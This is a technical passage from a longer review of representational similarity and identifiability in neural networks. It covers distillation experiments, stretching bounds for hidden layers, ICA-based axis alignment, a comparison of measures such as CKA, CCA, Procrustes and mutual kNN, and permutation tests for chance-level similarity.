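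So cross-entropy training alone doesn't explain why real networks' embeddings are so often close to linearly related. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the early phase of training may be part of the reason.

### Students that copy a teacher

Distillation trains a "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher" network. It is convenient for testing this because the experimenter chooses which distance to minimise. The 2026 experiments compared students that minimised the KL divergence from the teacher, the squared logit distance ($L_2$), or the sum of absolute logit differences ($L_1$). Minimising $L_1$ tends to make training more stable. Each dataset had five teachers, and each teacher had five students of each kind.

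The first dataset contained artificial points in the plane with seven labels, and the networks had two-dimensional embeddings. The second was CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional embeddings. The third, SUB, contains generated images of birds in 33 classes, and each image has one of 33 annotated attributes, such as crest colour. The SUB teachers learned both the classes and the attributes, in ten-dimensional embeddings, so that a linear probe could predict both.

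Besides the mean canonical correlation, Nielsen and colleagues report a stricter dissimilarity score. The exact theorem gives a formula for the matrix $A$ relating two networks, built from the unembeddings of $M + 1$ labels. The score is the root-mean-square distance between $f(x)$ and $A f'(x)$ over all inputs and all choices of those labels. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. Its size depends on the scale of the teacher's embeddings, so scores are comparable only within a dataset.

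| Dataset | Student | Label accuracy | Mean canonical correlation | Dissimilarity | Attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL | 0.999 | 0.58 | 49.5 | – |
| | $L_1$ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.44 | – |
| | $L_2$ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.20 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 0.515 | 87.6 | – |
| | $L_1$ | 0.492 | 0.767 | 4.56 | – |
| | $L_2$ | 0.493 | 0.763 | 0.66 | – |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.79 | 3100 | 0.06 |
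| | $L_1$ | 0.92 | 0.99 | 10.0 | 0.75 |
| | $L_2$ | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.6 | 0.72 |

On SUB, the KL students named the bird slightly more accurately than their teachers, which scored 0.91. But a linear probe recovered the attribute from the students' embeddings only 6% of the time, compared with 92% for the teachers and 3% by guessing. The students that matched logits kept most of the attribute information. This agrees with another theorem in the paper: if a linear probe reproduces a concept's probabilities exactly from the teacher, the error of the best probe on the student is at most a multiple of the squared logit distance. The loss of attribute information in the KL students could not have been inferred from their mean canonical correlation of 0.79.

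On the artificial data and on SUB, the logit-matching students also ended up with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise it. The comparison is therefore partly between better and worse copies of the teacher, and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss at equal KL divergence. It is good evidence that matching logits preserves a teacher's representation better, but weaker evidence that the counterexample explains what goes wrong in practice. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiments on language models, where their assumption of more labels than dimensions is most likely to hold.

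### Hidden layers

These results concern the last representation, which a dot product turns into logits. Interpretability researchers mostly study earlier layers, with several nonlinear layers between them and the output. The theorem by Nelson and colleagues covers these earlier layers, but it again assumes that both training runs reach the optimum and have identical outputs, so it does not solve the problem with KL divergence.

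Split the network at the layer of interest into an encoder $f$, which computes the representation, and a decoder $g$, which stands for all the later layers. Suppose that $g$ changes the distance between nearby points by a factor of at most $1 + L$, whether it stretches or shrinks them (mathematicians call such a map locally bi-Lipschitz). Then for two training runs with encoders $f$ and $f'$, some rigid map $h$, that is, a rotation, reflection or shift, satisfies

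$$\lVert f'(x) - h(f(x)) \rVert \;\le\; c_D \sqrt{2L + L^2}\;\Delta$$

for essentially every input. Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the representation space, meaning the largest distance between two representations, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends only on the number of dimensions $D$.

The proof uses the map $T = g'^{-1} \circ g$, which applies the first network's decoder and then inverts the second's. Since the two networks' outputs agree, $T$ takes the first network's representation of an input to the second's. Each decoder changes distances by a factor of at most $1 + L$, so $T$ changes them by a factor of at most $(1 + L)^2 = 1 + 2L + L^2$. No distance is larger than $\Delta$, so none changes by more than $(2L + L^2)\Delta$. By a geometric theorem of Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä, a map that nearly preserves all distances must lie near a rigid map, which preserves them exactly.

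An earlier layer has a stricter equivalence class than the last one because of the limit on stretching. If a network doubled one axis of a hidden layer, its later layers would have to halve that axis again, and a small $L$ excludes such layers.

For $L = 0.01$ the square root is 0.14, and for $L = 0.1$ it is 0.46, so reducing the stretching tenfold reduces the bound only about threefold. The constant $c_D$ is also large. In three dimensions it is about 18.8, so with $L = 0.01$ the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space, which excludes practically nothing. To guarantee an error below a tenth of the diameter, the later layers could not change distances by more than about 0.0014%. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the constant does not shrink as dimensions are added. The theorem is best read qualitatively, as showing that the less the later layers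 distort distances, the closer separate runs should be to rigid copies of each other.

The proof also needs a decoder that is smooth and never sends two representations to the same output, and a set of representations without holes or dents. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the limit on stretching is hard to check in a real network, but note that weight decay, residual connections and some kinds of normalisation push networks towards satisfying it. The proof does not seem to cover language models directly, because it needs outputs that agree exactly, and their last layer is identifiable only up to a linear map, which may itself stretch distances. One could take the logits as the output instead, but then $L$ must also include the stretching by the unembedding matrix.

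The trend does appear where an experimenter can control $L$. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits. Each autoencoder compressed an image to a two-dimensional representation and reconstructed the image from it. All linear layers were orthogonal, so only the activation function could distort distances. It left positive values unchanged and multiplied negative ones by $\alpha$, which was between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ the whole network is linear. They trained ten pairs for each of six values of $\alpha$ and discarded 11 of the 60 pairs because an autoencoder had converged badly. The error that remained after the best rigid map fell as the estimated $L$ fell, roughly along the predicted square-root curve.

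### Fixing the axes after training

A rigid map still leaves the individual coordinates without meaning. To remove this ambiguity, Nelson and colleagues whiten each network's representation, run ICA on it, and match the resulting components between networks by a signed permutation. They use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, to find the best one-to-one pairing, and flip the sign of any component that points the opposite way from its match.

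They prove that if two runs agree up to a linear map with error $\epsilon$, then after whitening and ICA they agree up to a signed permutation with error at most $K\epsilon + K'\epsilon^2$. The constants grow when the optimum that ICA finds is shallow, and when some direction of the representation has little variance, because whitening amplifies the noise in that direction. The components need not be independent, as long as ICA converges to a well-defined optimum in both runs.

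Among the off-the-shelf models mentioned earlier, ICA worked best on a pair of masked autoencoders. As a fraction of the diameter, the error was 0.197 with the best signed permutation of the raw coordinates, 0.145 after ICA, 0.109 with the best rigid map and 0.036 with the best linear map. The linear map removed two thirds of the error that the rigid map left, so these networks seem to differ by a good deal of stretching, which a near-rigid map can't correct. All these errors were measured on data the models were trained on, which may understate the linear map's error in particular, since it has the most freedom to fit. For the language model and the image classifier, the comparison used the layer just before the output, so it doesn't test the theorem about hidden layers.

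ICA can also move a representation closer to the true factors, under stronger assumptions. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its inputs perfectly. Nelson and colleagues tested this on four image datasets with known factors, using a modularity score that is 1 if every coordinate tracks a single factor. ICA raised the average for ordinary autoencoders from 0.39 to 0.65, above the 0.59 of the β-VAE, an autoencoder designed to separate factors. Most of the gain came from rendered scenes. On MPI3D, which consists of photographs of a real robot arm, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The protocol also used the true factors to select the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

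The largest application was to microscopy. OpenPhenom is a masked autoencoder for images of stained cells, and its representation mixes the biology with differences between experimental batches. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to tell cells with an edited gene from untreated ones and tested them on plates not used in training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. For the gene EIF3H, the score rose from 0.682 on the raw representation to 0.724 after whitening and 0.749 after ICA. Across the six genes, whitening added 0.008 to 0.042 and ICA added a further 0.004 to 0.025.

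A random rotation after whitening gave lower scores than ICA for all six genes. The choice of axes mattered because the classifiers were decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time. An ordinary linear probe would have performed equally well on every rotation. The result shows that ICA's axes are useful for generalising to new plates, but nobody knows the true factors in these images, so we can't tell whether the axes correspond to separate biological processes.

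### A retraining check

Anyone who can train a model twice can measure how repeatable its representation is. The following version of Nelson and colleagues' procedure adds a held-out test.

1. Train the same architecture on the same data with two random seeds, and record one layer's activations in both networks for the same new inputs. Use many more inputs than the layer has dimensions, and split them into two halves.
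2. On the first half, fit the best rigid map with an overall scale, and the best linear map. On the second half, measure the average distance that remains and divide it by the diameter.
3. Using the first half, whiten each network separately, run ICA, and match the components by a signed permutation. Drop directions with almost no variance before whitening, since they would contribute only amplified noise.
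4. In the whitened coordinates, measure the error on the second half for the best signed permutation without ICA, for ICA, and for the best rigid map. Then compute

$$\text{ICA efficiency} = \frac{\text{permutation error} - \text{ICA error}}{\text{permutation error} - \text{rigid error}}.$$

For the pair of masked autoencoders above, the published errors give $(0.197 - 0.145)/(0.197 - 0.109)$, or 59%. If the denominator is close to zero, the ratio is meaningless, because the raw coordinates already match about as well as any rotation could make them.

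A small linear error supports claims about linear probes, and a small rigid error also supports claims about distances and cosines. If the rigid error is small, an efficiency close to 1 means that ICA finds nearly the same axes each time. The check covers whole representations, so individual sparse features need a separate test. Two runs are a small sample, and a third or fourth would show how much the errors vary.

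Even when many runs agree, they may all be wrong about the factors behind the data. Among the digit autoencoders, the runs with the least distortion agreed with each other best but reconstructed the digits worse than runs with more distortion. They agreed because the restriction on the network forced every run into much the same imperfect compression.

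## Choosing a measure of similarity between representations

The retraining check gives a separate error for each class of transformation, but most studies reduce the comparison of two networks to a single score, and the choice of score can change the conclusion. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more alike as the models improve. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) points out that Huh's group saw this trend when they compared lists of nearest neighbours, but only a very weak trend when they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds a similar difference between measures after correcting for chance.

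### Ignoring what the question treats as irrelevant

A similarity measure should ignore all transformations that are irrelevant to the research question, and no others. For example, a researcher may want to know whether two classifiers' final embeddings differ in ways detectable from their predictions. With enough labels, predictions determine the embeddings only up to an invertible linear map, so the score shouldn't change under such maps. A score that also ignored nonlinear distortions would miss real differences, while one that ignored only rotations would include differences that can't be detected from predictions.

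Distances between representations matter when the question is whether a search for similar documents returns the same results with either network. A score that ignores all linear maps would ignore differences in distance that can affect those results. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) describes the same difficulty of deciding which properties of a representation are arbitrary, such as the order of its coordinates, and which are fundamental.

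### The common measures

Let $X$ and $Y$ be matrices of the two networks' activations, with the mean of each column subtracted. Each row corresponds to one input, and the inputs are in the same order in both matrices. The table follows the definitions collected for the *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024). "Rigid maps" are rotations, reflections and shifts.

| Measure | Formula | Ignores | Typical failure |
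|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | average of the canonical correlations $\sigma_i$ | invertible linear maps and shifts | counts a faint direction as much as a strong one |
| SVCCA | the same, after keeping the principal components that explain 99% of the variance | rigid maps, overall scale | discards faint directions that may matter |
| PWCCA | $\sum_i \alpha_i \sigma_i / \sum_i \alpha_i$ | for $Y$, invertible linear maps; for $X$, reordering, sign flips and overall scale | changes if $X$ and $Y$ swap places |
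| Linear CKA | $\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2 \,/\, (\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F)$ | rigid maps, overall scale | a few strong directions dominate |
| Kernel CKA | CKA with similarities $\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2s^2)$ | rigid maps; overall scale only if $s$ adapts to it | depends on the width $s$ |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | correlation between two lists of pairwise dissimilarities | with Euclidean distances, rigid maps and overall scale | depends on the chosen dissimilarity |
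| Orthogonal Procrustes | $\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F$ over orthogonal $Q$, after scaling $X$ and $Y$ to norm 1 | rigid maps, overall scale | counts stretching that a linear decoder could undo |
| Mutual kNN | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i) \rvert / k$ | anything that keeps each input's $k$ nearest neighbours | misses changes in the large-scale layout |

Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) and projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) are both designed to keep CCA from giving weight to noise. SVCCA removes the directions with the least variance before applying CCA. PWCCA gives each canonical correlation a weight $\alpha_i$ that measures how much the corresponding projection contributes to the activations in $X$. It computes this weight by summing the absolute inner products of the projection with every column of $X$. The sum depends on the choice of axes, so even a rotation of $X$ can change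 the score.

CKA starts from the similarities between inputs within each network. If $K$ and $L$ are the two matrices of similarities, and $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the means, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KHKH)\ \mathrm{tr}(LHLH)}}.$$

With dot products as similarities, this reduces to the linear formula in the table, in which each direction's variance is squared. Suppose two networks share one direction with variance 100, and each has 50 further directions with variance 1 that are uncorrelated with anything in the other network. With unlimited data, linear CKA is $100^2/(100^2 + 50) = 0.995$, while the mean canonical correlation is $1/51$, or 0.02. If the low-variance directions are noise, CKA is the more useful measure. But if a probe can find a concept in one network's low-variance directions, the CKA of 0.995 is misleading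 because the other network lacks that concept.

Kernel CKA replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with distance, and the width $s$ sets how close two representations must be to count as similar. As $s$ shrinks, each input becomes similar only to itself, both similarity matrices approach the identity, and the score approaches 1 for any two networks that give every input a distinct representation. As $s$ grows, the score approaches linear CKA. A kernel CKA score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the width.

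RSA, which comes from neuroscience, is a family of measures. Klabunde and colleagues computed the dissimilarities with Pearson correlations between activation vectors and compared the resulting lists using Spearman's rank correlation. A Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's average over its coordinates, and a rotation can change that average, so this version of RSA isn't invariant to rotations.

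The Procrustes distance has an exact solution. For any orthogonal $Q$,

$$\lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top X^\top Y),$$

so the best $Q$ makes the last trace as large as possible. Take the singular value decomposition $X^\top Y = U S V^\top$. The trace equals $\mathrm{tr}(V^\top Q^\top U S)$, and because $V^\top Q^\top U$ is orthogonal, none of its diagonal entries exceeds 1. The trace can therefore be at most the sum of the singular values, and $Q = UV^\top$ reaches it. With both norms equal to 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice this sum. It ranges from 0 to 2. For the two networks with one strong shared direction it is $2 - 2 \times 100/150 = 0.67$, a far less favourable verdict than CKA's, because variances enter without being squared.

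Mutual kNN uses only the order of distances near each input. In the four-label example from the previous section, the classes B and C trade places. If each embedding in that example is replaced with a tight cloud of a hundred inputs that moves as a whole, every input keeps its neighbours at $k = 10$. The mutual kNN score is then 1, although the mean canonical correlation is about 0.5.

Representations may also lie along curves. One network might arrange ages along a straight line and another along a tight spiral. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distances are poorly suited to highly curved arrangements.

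### One stretched axis

Let $X$ have the rows $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and let $Y$ be $X$ with its first coordinate tripled. Then $X^\top X$ has the diagonal entries 2 and 2, $Y^\top Y$ has 18 and 2, and $X^\top Y$ has 6 and 2, with zeros elsewhere. Linear CKA is

$$\frac{6^2 + 2^2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2}\ \sqrt{18^2 + 2^2}} = \frac{40}{51.2} = 0.78.$$

The norms of $X$ and $Y$ are 2 and $\sqrt{20}$, so after normalisation the singular values of $X^\top Y$ add up to $8/(2\sqrt{20}) = 0.894$, and the squared Procrustes distance is $2 - 2 \times 0.894 = 0.21$.

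| Measure | Result | Value for identical representations |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA, SVCCA, PWCCA | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 0.78 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance | 0.21 | 0 |
| RSA, cosine | 1 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Pearson | 0.32 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean distance, Spearman | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 1$, Euclidean | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 1$, cosine | 1 | 1 |

In $X$, the nearest neighbours of $(0,1)$ are the two points on the horizontal axis, 1.41 away, and $(0,-1)$ is the farthest point. In $Y$, the points on the horizontal axis are 3.16 away, so $(0,-1)$ is the nearest. Only the two points on the horizontal axis keep their nearest neighbours, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 0.5 if we break ties the same way in $X$ and $Y$. Cosines don't change because every point stays on its axis.

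A score of 1 is right for someone who plans to fit linear probes, because a refitted probe works equally well on $Y$, but it would badly mislead someone who plans to retrieve neighbours by Euclidean distance. The label "RSA" alone fits three of these results, which range from 0 to 1.

If the factor were 10 instead of 3, the first coordinate would account for 99.01% of the variance in $Y$. SVCCA with the usual threshold would then delete the second coordinate and still give a perfect score for the first.

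### Tests against known differences between models

A measure's formula shows what it ignores, but not whether it detects the differences that matter in trained networks. Klabunde and colleagues tested 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Some tests compare all 45 pairs of ten models that differ only in their random seed, and check whether less similar pairs also differ more in accuracy or in their predictions. Other tests use groups of five models, with training deliberately varied between groups. For example, one group learned from correct labels and another from random ones. A good measure should rate two models from the same group as more similar than two from different groups. In the last test, a good measure should rate layers of a network as less similar the farther apart they are.

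The table gives some of the results, first for the language model BERT on film reviews and then for the image classifier ResNet-18. The first and last columns contain rank correlations. The middle two contain the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the measure separates the groups perfectly. With five groups of five, random guessing would score about 0.17.

| Measure | Difference in predictions | Random labels | Shortcut features | Layer distance |
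|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVCCA | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.64 / 0.20 |
| PWCCA | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.97 |
| Procrustes | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.55 |
| kNN (Jaccard) | 0.54 / 0.36 | 0.35 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

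The Jaccard version of kNN divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two lists, so two lists of 10 that share 5 neighbours score 0.33 instead of 0.5. Some models learned to rely more than others on "shortcut features", which are artificial clues to the label. Most measures detect this reliance perfectly in ResNet-18 and poorly in BERT.

No measure did well everywhere. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the related distance correlation for language models, Jaccard similarity for vision, and neighbour-based measures for graphs.

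Their results also support the rule for choosing a measure, because the overall scale of the activations is informative for some questions but not others. They ran the Procrustes distance with and without scaling the activations to norm 1. Removing the scaling raised its score for telling apart BERT models trained on different labels from 0.49 to 0.86, but on a graph network it lowered the distance's correlation with differences in predictions from 0.63 to −0.18.

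I would not put much weight on small differences between measures in these tests. Each model appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. All the models are classifiers, and the benchmark covers only their last hidden layer, except in the test of layer distance. Klabunde and colleagues also concede that two models may behave identically and still work differently inside.

Khandaita and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, reran the tests based on predictions with the benchmark's own code and trained models. The results differed widely between architectures. The correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy was 0.48 for SmolLM2, a language model, but −0.06 for BERT. Among image classifiers, it ranged from 0.36 for ResNet-18 to −0.20 for VGG19. So even a recommendation for one kind of data may not hold for every architecture.

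Khandaita and Gerken also propose a measure that compares whole networks. It turns each layer's similarities into the transition probabilities of a random walk between inputs, multiplies the matrices of several layers, and applies CKA to the products. Its correlations with accuracy differences were 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, the best in both cases. A harder test used BERT models that differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, with accuracy on unfamiliar data as the target. The new measure reached a rank correlation of 0.41, while Procrustes, CKA and PWCCA reached at most 0.24. However, the best choice of layers depended on the test, and a user without a known answer has no test to guide that choice.

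### More features than neurons

All of these scores can be low for networks that represent exactly the same things. Many interpretability researchers think that networks store more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, model it as $y = Az$, where $z$ contains $n$ features, $y$ contains $m$ activations, and $m < n$. If the features are uncorrelated with equal variance, then linear CKA between two networks with matrices $A$ and $B$ approaches

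$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_A G_B)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_A^2)\ \mathrm{tr}(G_B^2)}}, \qquad G_A = A^\top A, \quad G_B = B^\top B.$$

The score now depends only on how each network arranges the features, not on the features themselves. RSA based on dot products has the same limit. For independent Gaussian matrices, the score is about $m/(m + n + 1)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ features and $m = 100$ neurons per network, that is 0.09, even though both networks carry all 1,000 features. If only a few features are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder can still recover them from either network.

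A pair of networks that shares fewer of its features can even score higher. Suppose a second pair has 500 neurons and 1,000 features per network, and shares half of those features. The same calculation gives $0.5 \times 500/1501 = 0.17$, nearly twice the score of the pair that shares all its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. Scores in this model can be low even without compression, since two networks with 1,000 neurons and the same 1,000 features score 0.5. The assumption of independent random matrices is pessimistic, because networks with similar training may arrange their features in similar ways.

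To undo the effect, Liu and colleagues compare sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. In simulations with known features, this recovered most of the lost similarity. On pairs of the image models DINO and CLIP, sparse features from one model usually predicted the other model's activations better than raw activations did. This result is weaker evidence because the researchers trained the autoencoders partly to predict the other model's activations and gave them twice as many dimensions.

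### Comparing matched concepts

Sparse features can also help show what makes two models similar. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) notes that most scores measure only how similar the models are. If each feature stands for a concept, a researcher can match concepts between the models one by one and inspect those that have no match.

Bangachev and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of 30 representations of captioned photographs. With the feature activations of two models in matrices $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, their score is

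$$\max_{\Pi} \frac{\langle Z_1, Z_2 \Pi \rangle}{\lVert Z_1 \rVert\, \lVert Z_2 \rVert},$$

where $\Pi$ runs over all ways of reordering the features. The score exceeded a shuffled baseline by thousands of standard deviations, which excludes chance but doesn't reveal how many concepts match. They also compared neighbour lists, which require no matching. With $k = 10$, sparse features usually agreed more than the original activations, especially between images and text.

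A matched score is strict because it ignores only the order of the features and the overall scale. Suppose one model has a "dog" feature that is active on four photographs, while the other has a "poodle" feature for two of them and a "terrier" feature for the other two. The best match scores 0.5, although the two narrow features add up exactly to the broad one. Autoencoders trained on the same activations can differ in this way, so a low score may be due to differences between the autoencoders rather than between the models.

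Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Translation means that encoding an input with the first model's autoencoder and decoding it with the second's gives the second model's activations. Concept consistency means that the same input activates the same features in both models. They trained autoencoders on three image models with different objectives and scored both properties, partly by testing whether probes and interventions based on one model's concepts also work on the other's.

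| Additional training objective | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If the decoders were invertible, each property would imply the other. In practice, neither implied the other, so "the models share concepts" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which property they mean.

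Dhimoila and colleagues found that their combined alignment score agreed moderately with human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a concept in one model, then chose which of two sets of images belonged to the matching concept in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for high-scoring concepts as for low-scoring ones. For example, if participants were right 60% of the time on low-scoring concepts, they would be right about 69% of the time on high-scoring ones.

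Concept-based scores do not always match human judgement better than older ones. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) compared words within a single model by the overlap between their active sparse features. This reproduced human groupings of concepts slightly less well than plain cosine similarity did.

### Why a high score does not establish identifiability

Every measure here compares two given representations, but a claim of statistical identifiability covers all pairs of networks that could reach the training optimum, whether or not anyone has trained them. Even if ten runs have nearly perfect similarity scores, an eleventh solution could fit the data equally well and arrange its classes differently. The ten may agree because the optimiser or the initialisation favours one of many solutions.

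A low score can refute a claim only if the measure matches the claim's equivalence class. In the example with the stretched axis, CKA is 0.78, but this is not evidence against linear identifiability, because the two representations differ by an invertible linear map and suitable unembeddings would give them identical predictions. The networks with one strong shared direction have a CKA of 0.995, but no linear map takes one to the other. If both had reached the optimum, they would be a counterexample to linear identifiability despite their high score. The mean canonical correlation classifies both cases correctly because it is invariant to exactly the maps that the claim allows.

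Structural identifiability is further out of reach, because the true factors don't appear in any of the formulas.

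## Testing whether measured similarity exceeds chance

Two networks can have a high similarity score even if they have nothing in common. For example, the linear CKA between two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, is about 0.80. The score is lower for tables with fewer columns, so in a study that compares progressively larger networks, similarity scores can rise even when the networks have nothing in common.

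### What unrelated representations score

Let $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ rows, one per input, and $d$ columns, with every entry drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Linear CKA divides $\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of $X^\top Y$, by $\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F$. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ products of independent numbers, so it has mean 0 and variance $n$, and its expected square is $n$. Squares cannot cancel when added, so the numerator is about $nd^2$ even though $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated.

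In $X^\top X$, the $d(d-1)$ entries off the diagonal also have an expected square of $n$. Each of the $d$ diagonal entries is a sum of $n$ squares, with an expected square of $n^2 + 2n$. Together they give

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F^2 = d(n^2 + 2n) + d(d-1)n = nd(n + d + 1),$$

and the same holds for $Y$. In large tables these quantities stay close to their expectations, so

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d+1)} = \frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

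For $n = 1{,}024$, this is $768/1793 = 0.43$ at a width of 768 and $4096/5121 = 0.80$ at a width of 4,096. With 100,000 inputs, the value at a width of 4,096 drops to 0.04.

Canonical correlations have an even higher chance level. After centring, the columns of each table span a $d$-dimensional subspace of a space with $n-1$ dimensions. The squared canonical correlations add up to $\mathrm{tr}(P_X P_Y)$, where $P_X$ and $P_Y$ are the projections onto the two subspaces. If the second subspace has a random orientation, $P_Y$ is on average $d/(n-1)$ times the identity. The sum is then $d^2/(n-1)$ on average, so the mean squared canonical correlation is $d/(n-1)$ on average. Once $d$ reaches $n-1$, both subspaces fill the whole space and every canonical correlation is exactly 1, whatever the networks have learned. Testing linear identifiability with mean CCA therefore requires many more inputs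 than dimensions.

By contrast, the expected mutual kNN score for unrelated representations does not depend on their width. An input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the second network are a random choice from the $n-1$ other inputs, so each of its neighbours in the first network is among them with probability $k/(n-1)$. The expected fraction of shared neighbours is therefore also $k/(n-1)$.

| Measure, with $n = 1{,}024$ | Chance level | $d = 768$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
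|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $d/(n+d+1)$ | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | $d/(n-1)$, at most 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | $k/(n-1)$ | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |

Trained networks do not spread their variance evenly over all directions, so the Gaussian figures usually overstate their chance level for CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of shuffling the inputs of one network:

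$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\, \mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad \mathrm{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. The participation ratio PR measures the effective number of dimensions. It is $d$ if all the variances are equal and 1 if all the variance lies along one direction. In the earlier example, two networks share one direction of variance 100 and each has 50 unrelated directions of variance 1. Their participation ratio is $150^2/10{,}050 = 2.2$, so with 1,024 inputs the chance level is only 0.002. The networks' width therefore does not explain their CKA of 0.995, which was misleading for other reasons.

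*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compares two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity in response to the same photographs. CKA between the classifiers and magnetic recordings (MEG) rose from layer to layer. Shuffling the recordings, which paired the network's response to one photograph with the brain's response to another, left the curve unchanged, so the rise was not evidence that the classifiers and brains represent the photographs similarly. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself, was zero for MEG and slightly positive for brain scans (fMRI). Shi and colleagues prove that debiased CKA averages exactly zero over all shuffles. Its standard deviation is about 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs.

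### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so they often score every pair and report the maximum. Two networks with 32 layers each give 1,024 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the largest would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Gröger and colleagues prove that this excess over the mean grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. In their simulations, the maximum CKA between random layers was higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two layers. Adjacent layers of a real network resemble each other, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller than the number of pairs.

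For debiased CKA on 1,024 inputs, 3.2 standard deviations are less than 0.005. The chance level of ordinary CKA also differs between layers. It is higher for layers whose variance spreads over many directions, so choosing the maximum score tends to select those layers.

### The permutation test and the calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level for each measure by shuffling instead of deriving it. For a single pair of representations, the procedure is as follows.

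1. Choose a number of shuffles $K$ and a significance level $\alpha$, for example 200 and 0.05.
2. Compute the score $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ with the inputs correctly paired.
3. Put the rows of $Y$ in random order and compute the score again. Do this $K$ times.
4. Sort all $K + 1$ scores, including $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$. The threshold $\tau$ is the score in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1) \rceil$ from the bottom, here the 191st of 201.
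5. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$, add 1, and divide by $K+1$. This is the p-value, and with 200 shuffles it cannot be lower than 1/201.
6. Compute the calibrated score

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right),$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1.

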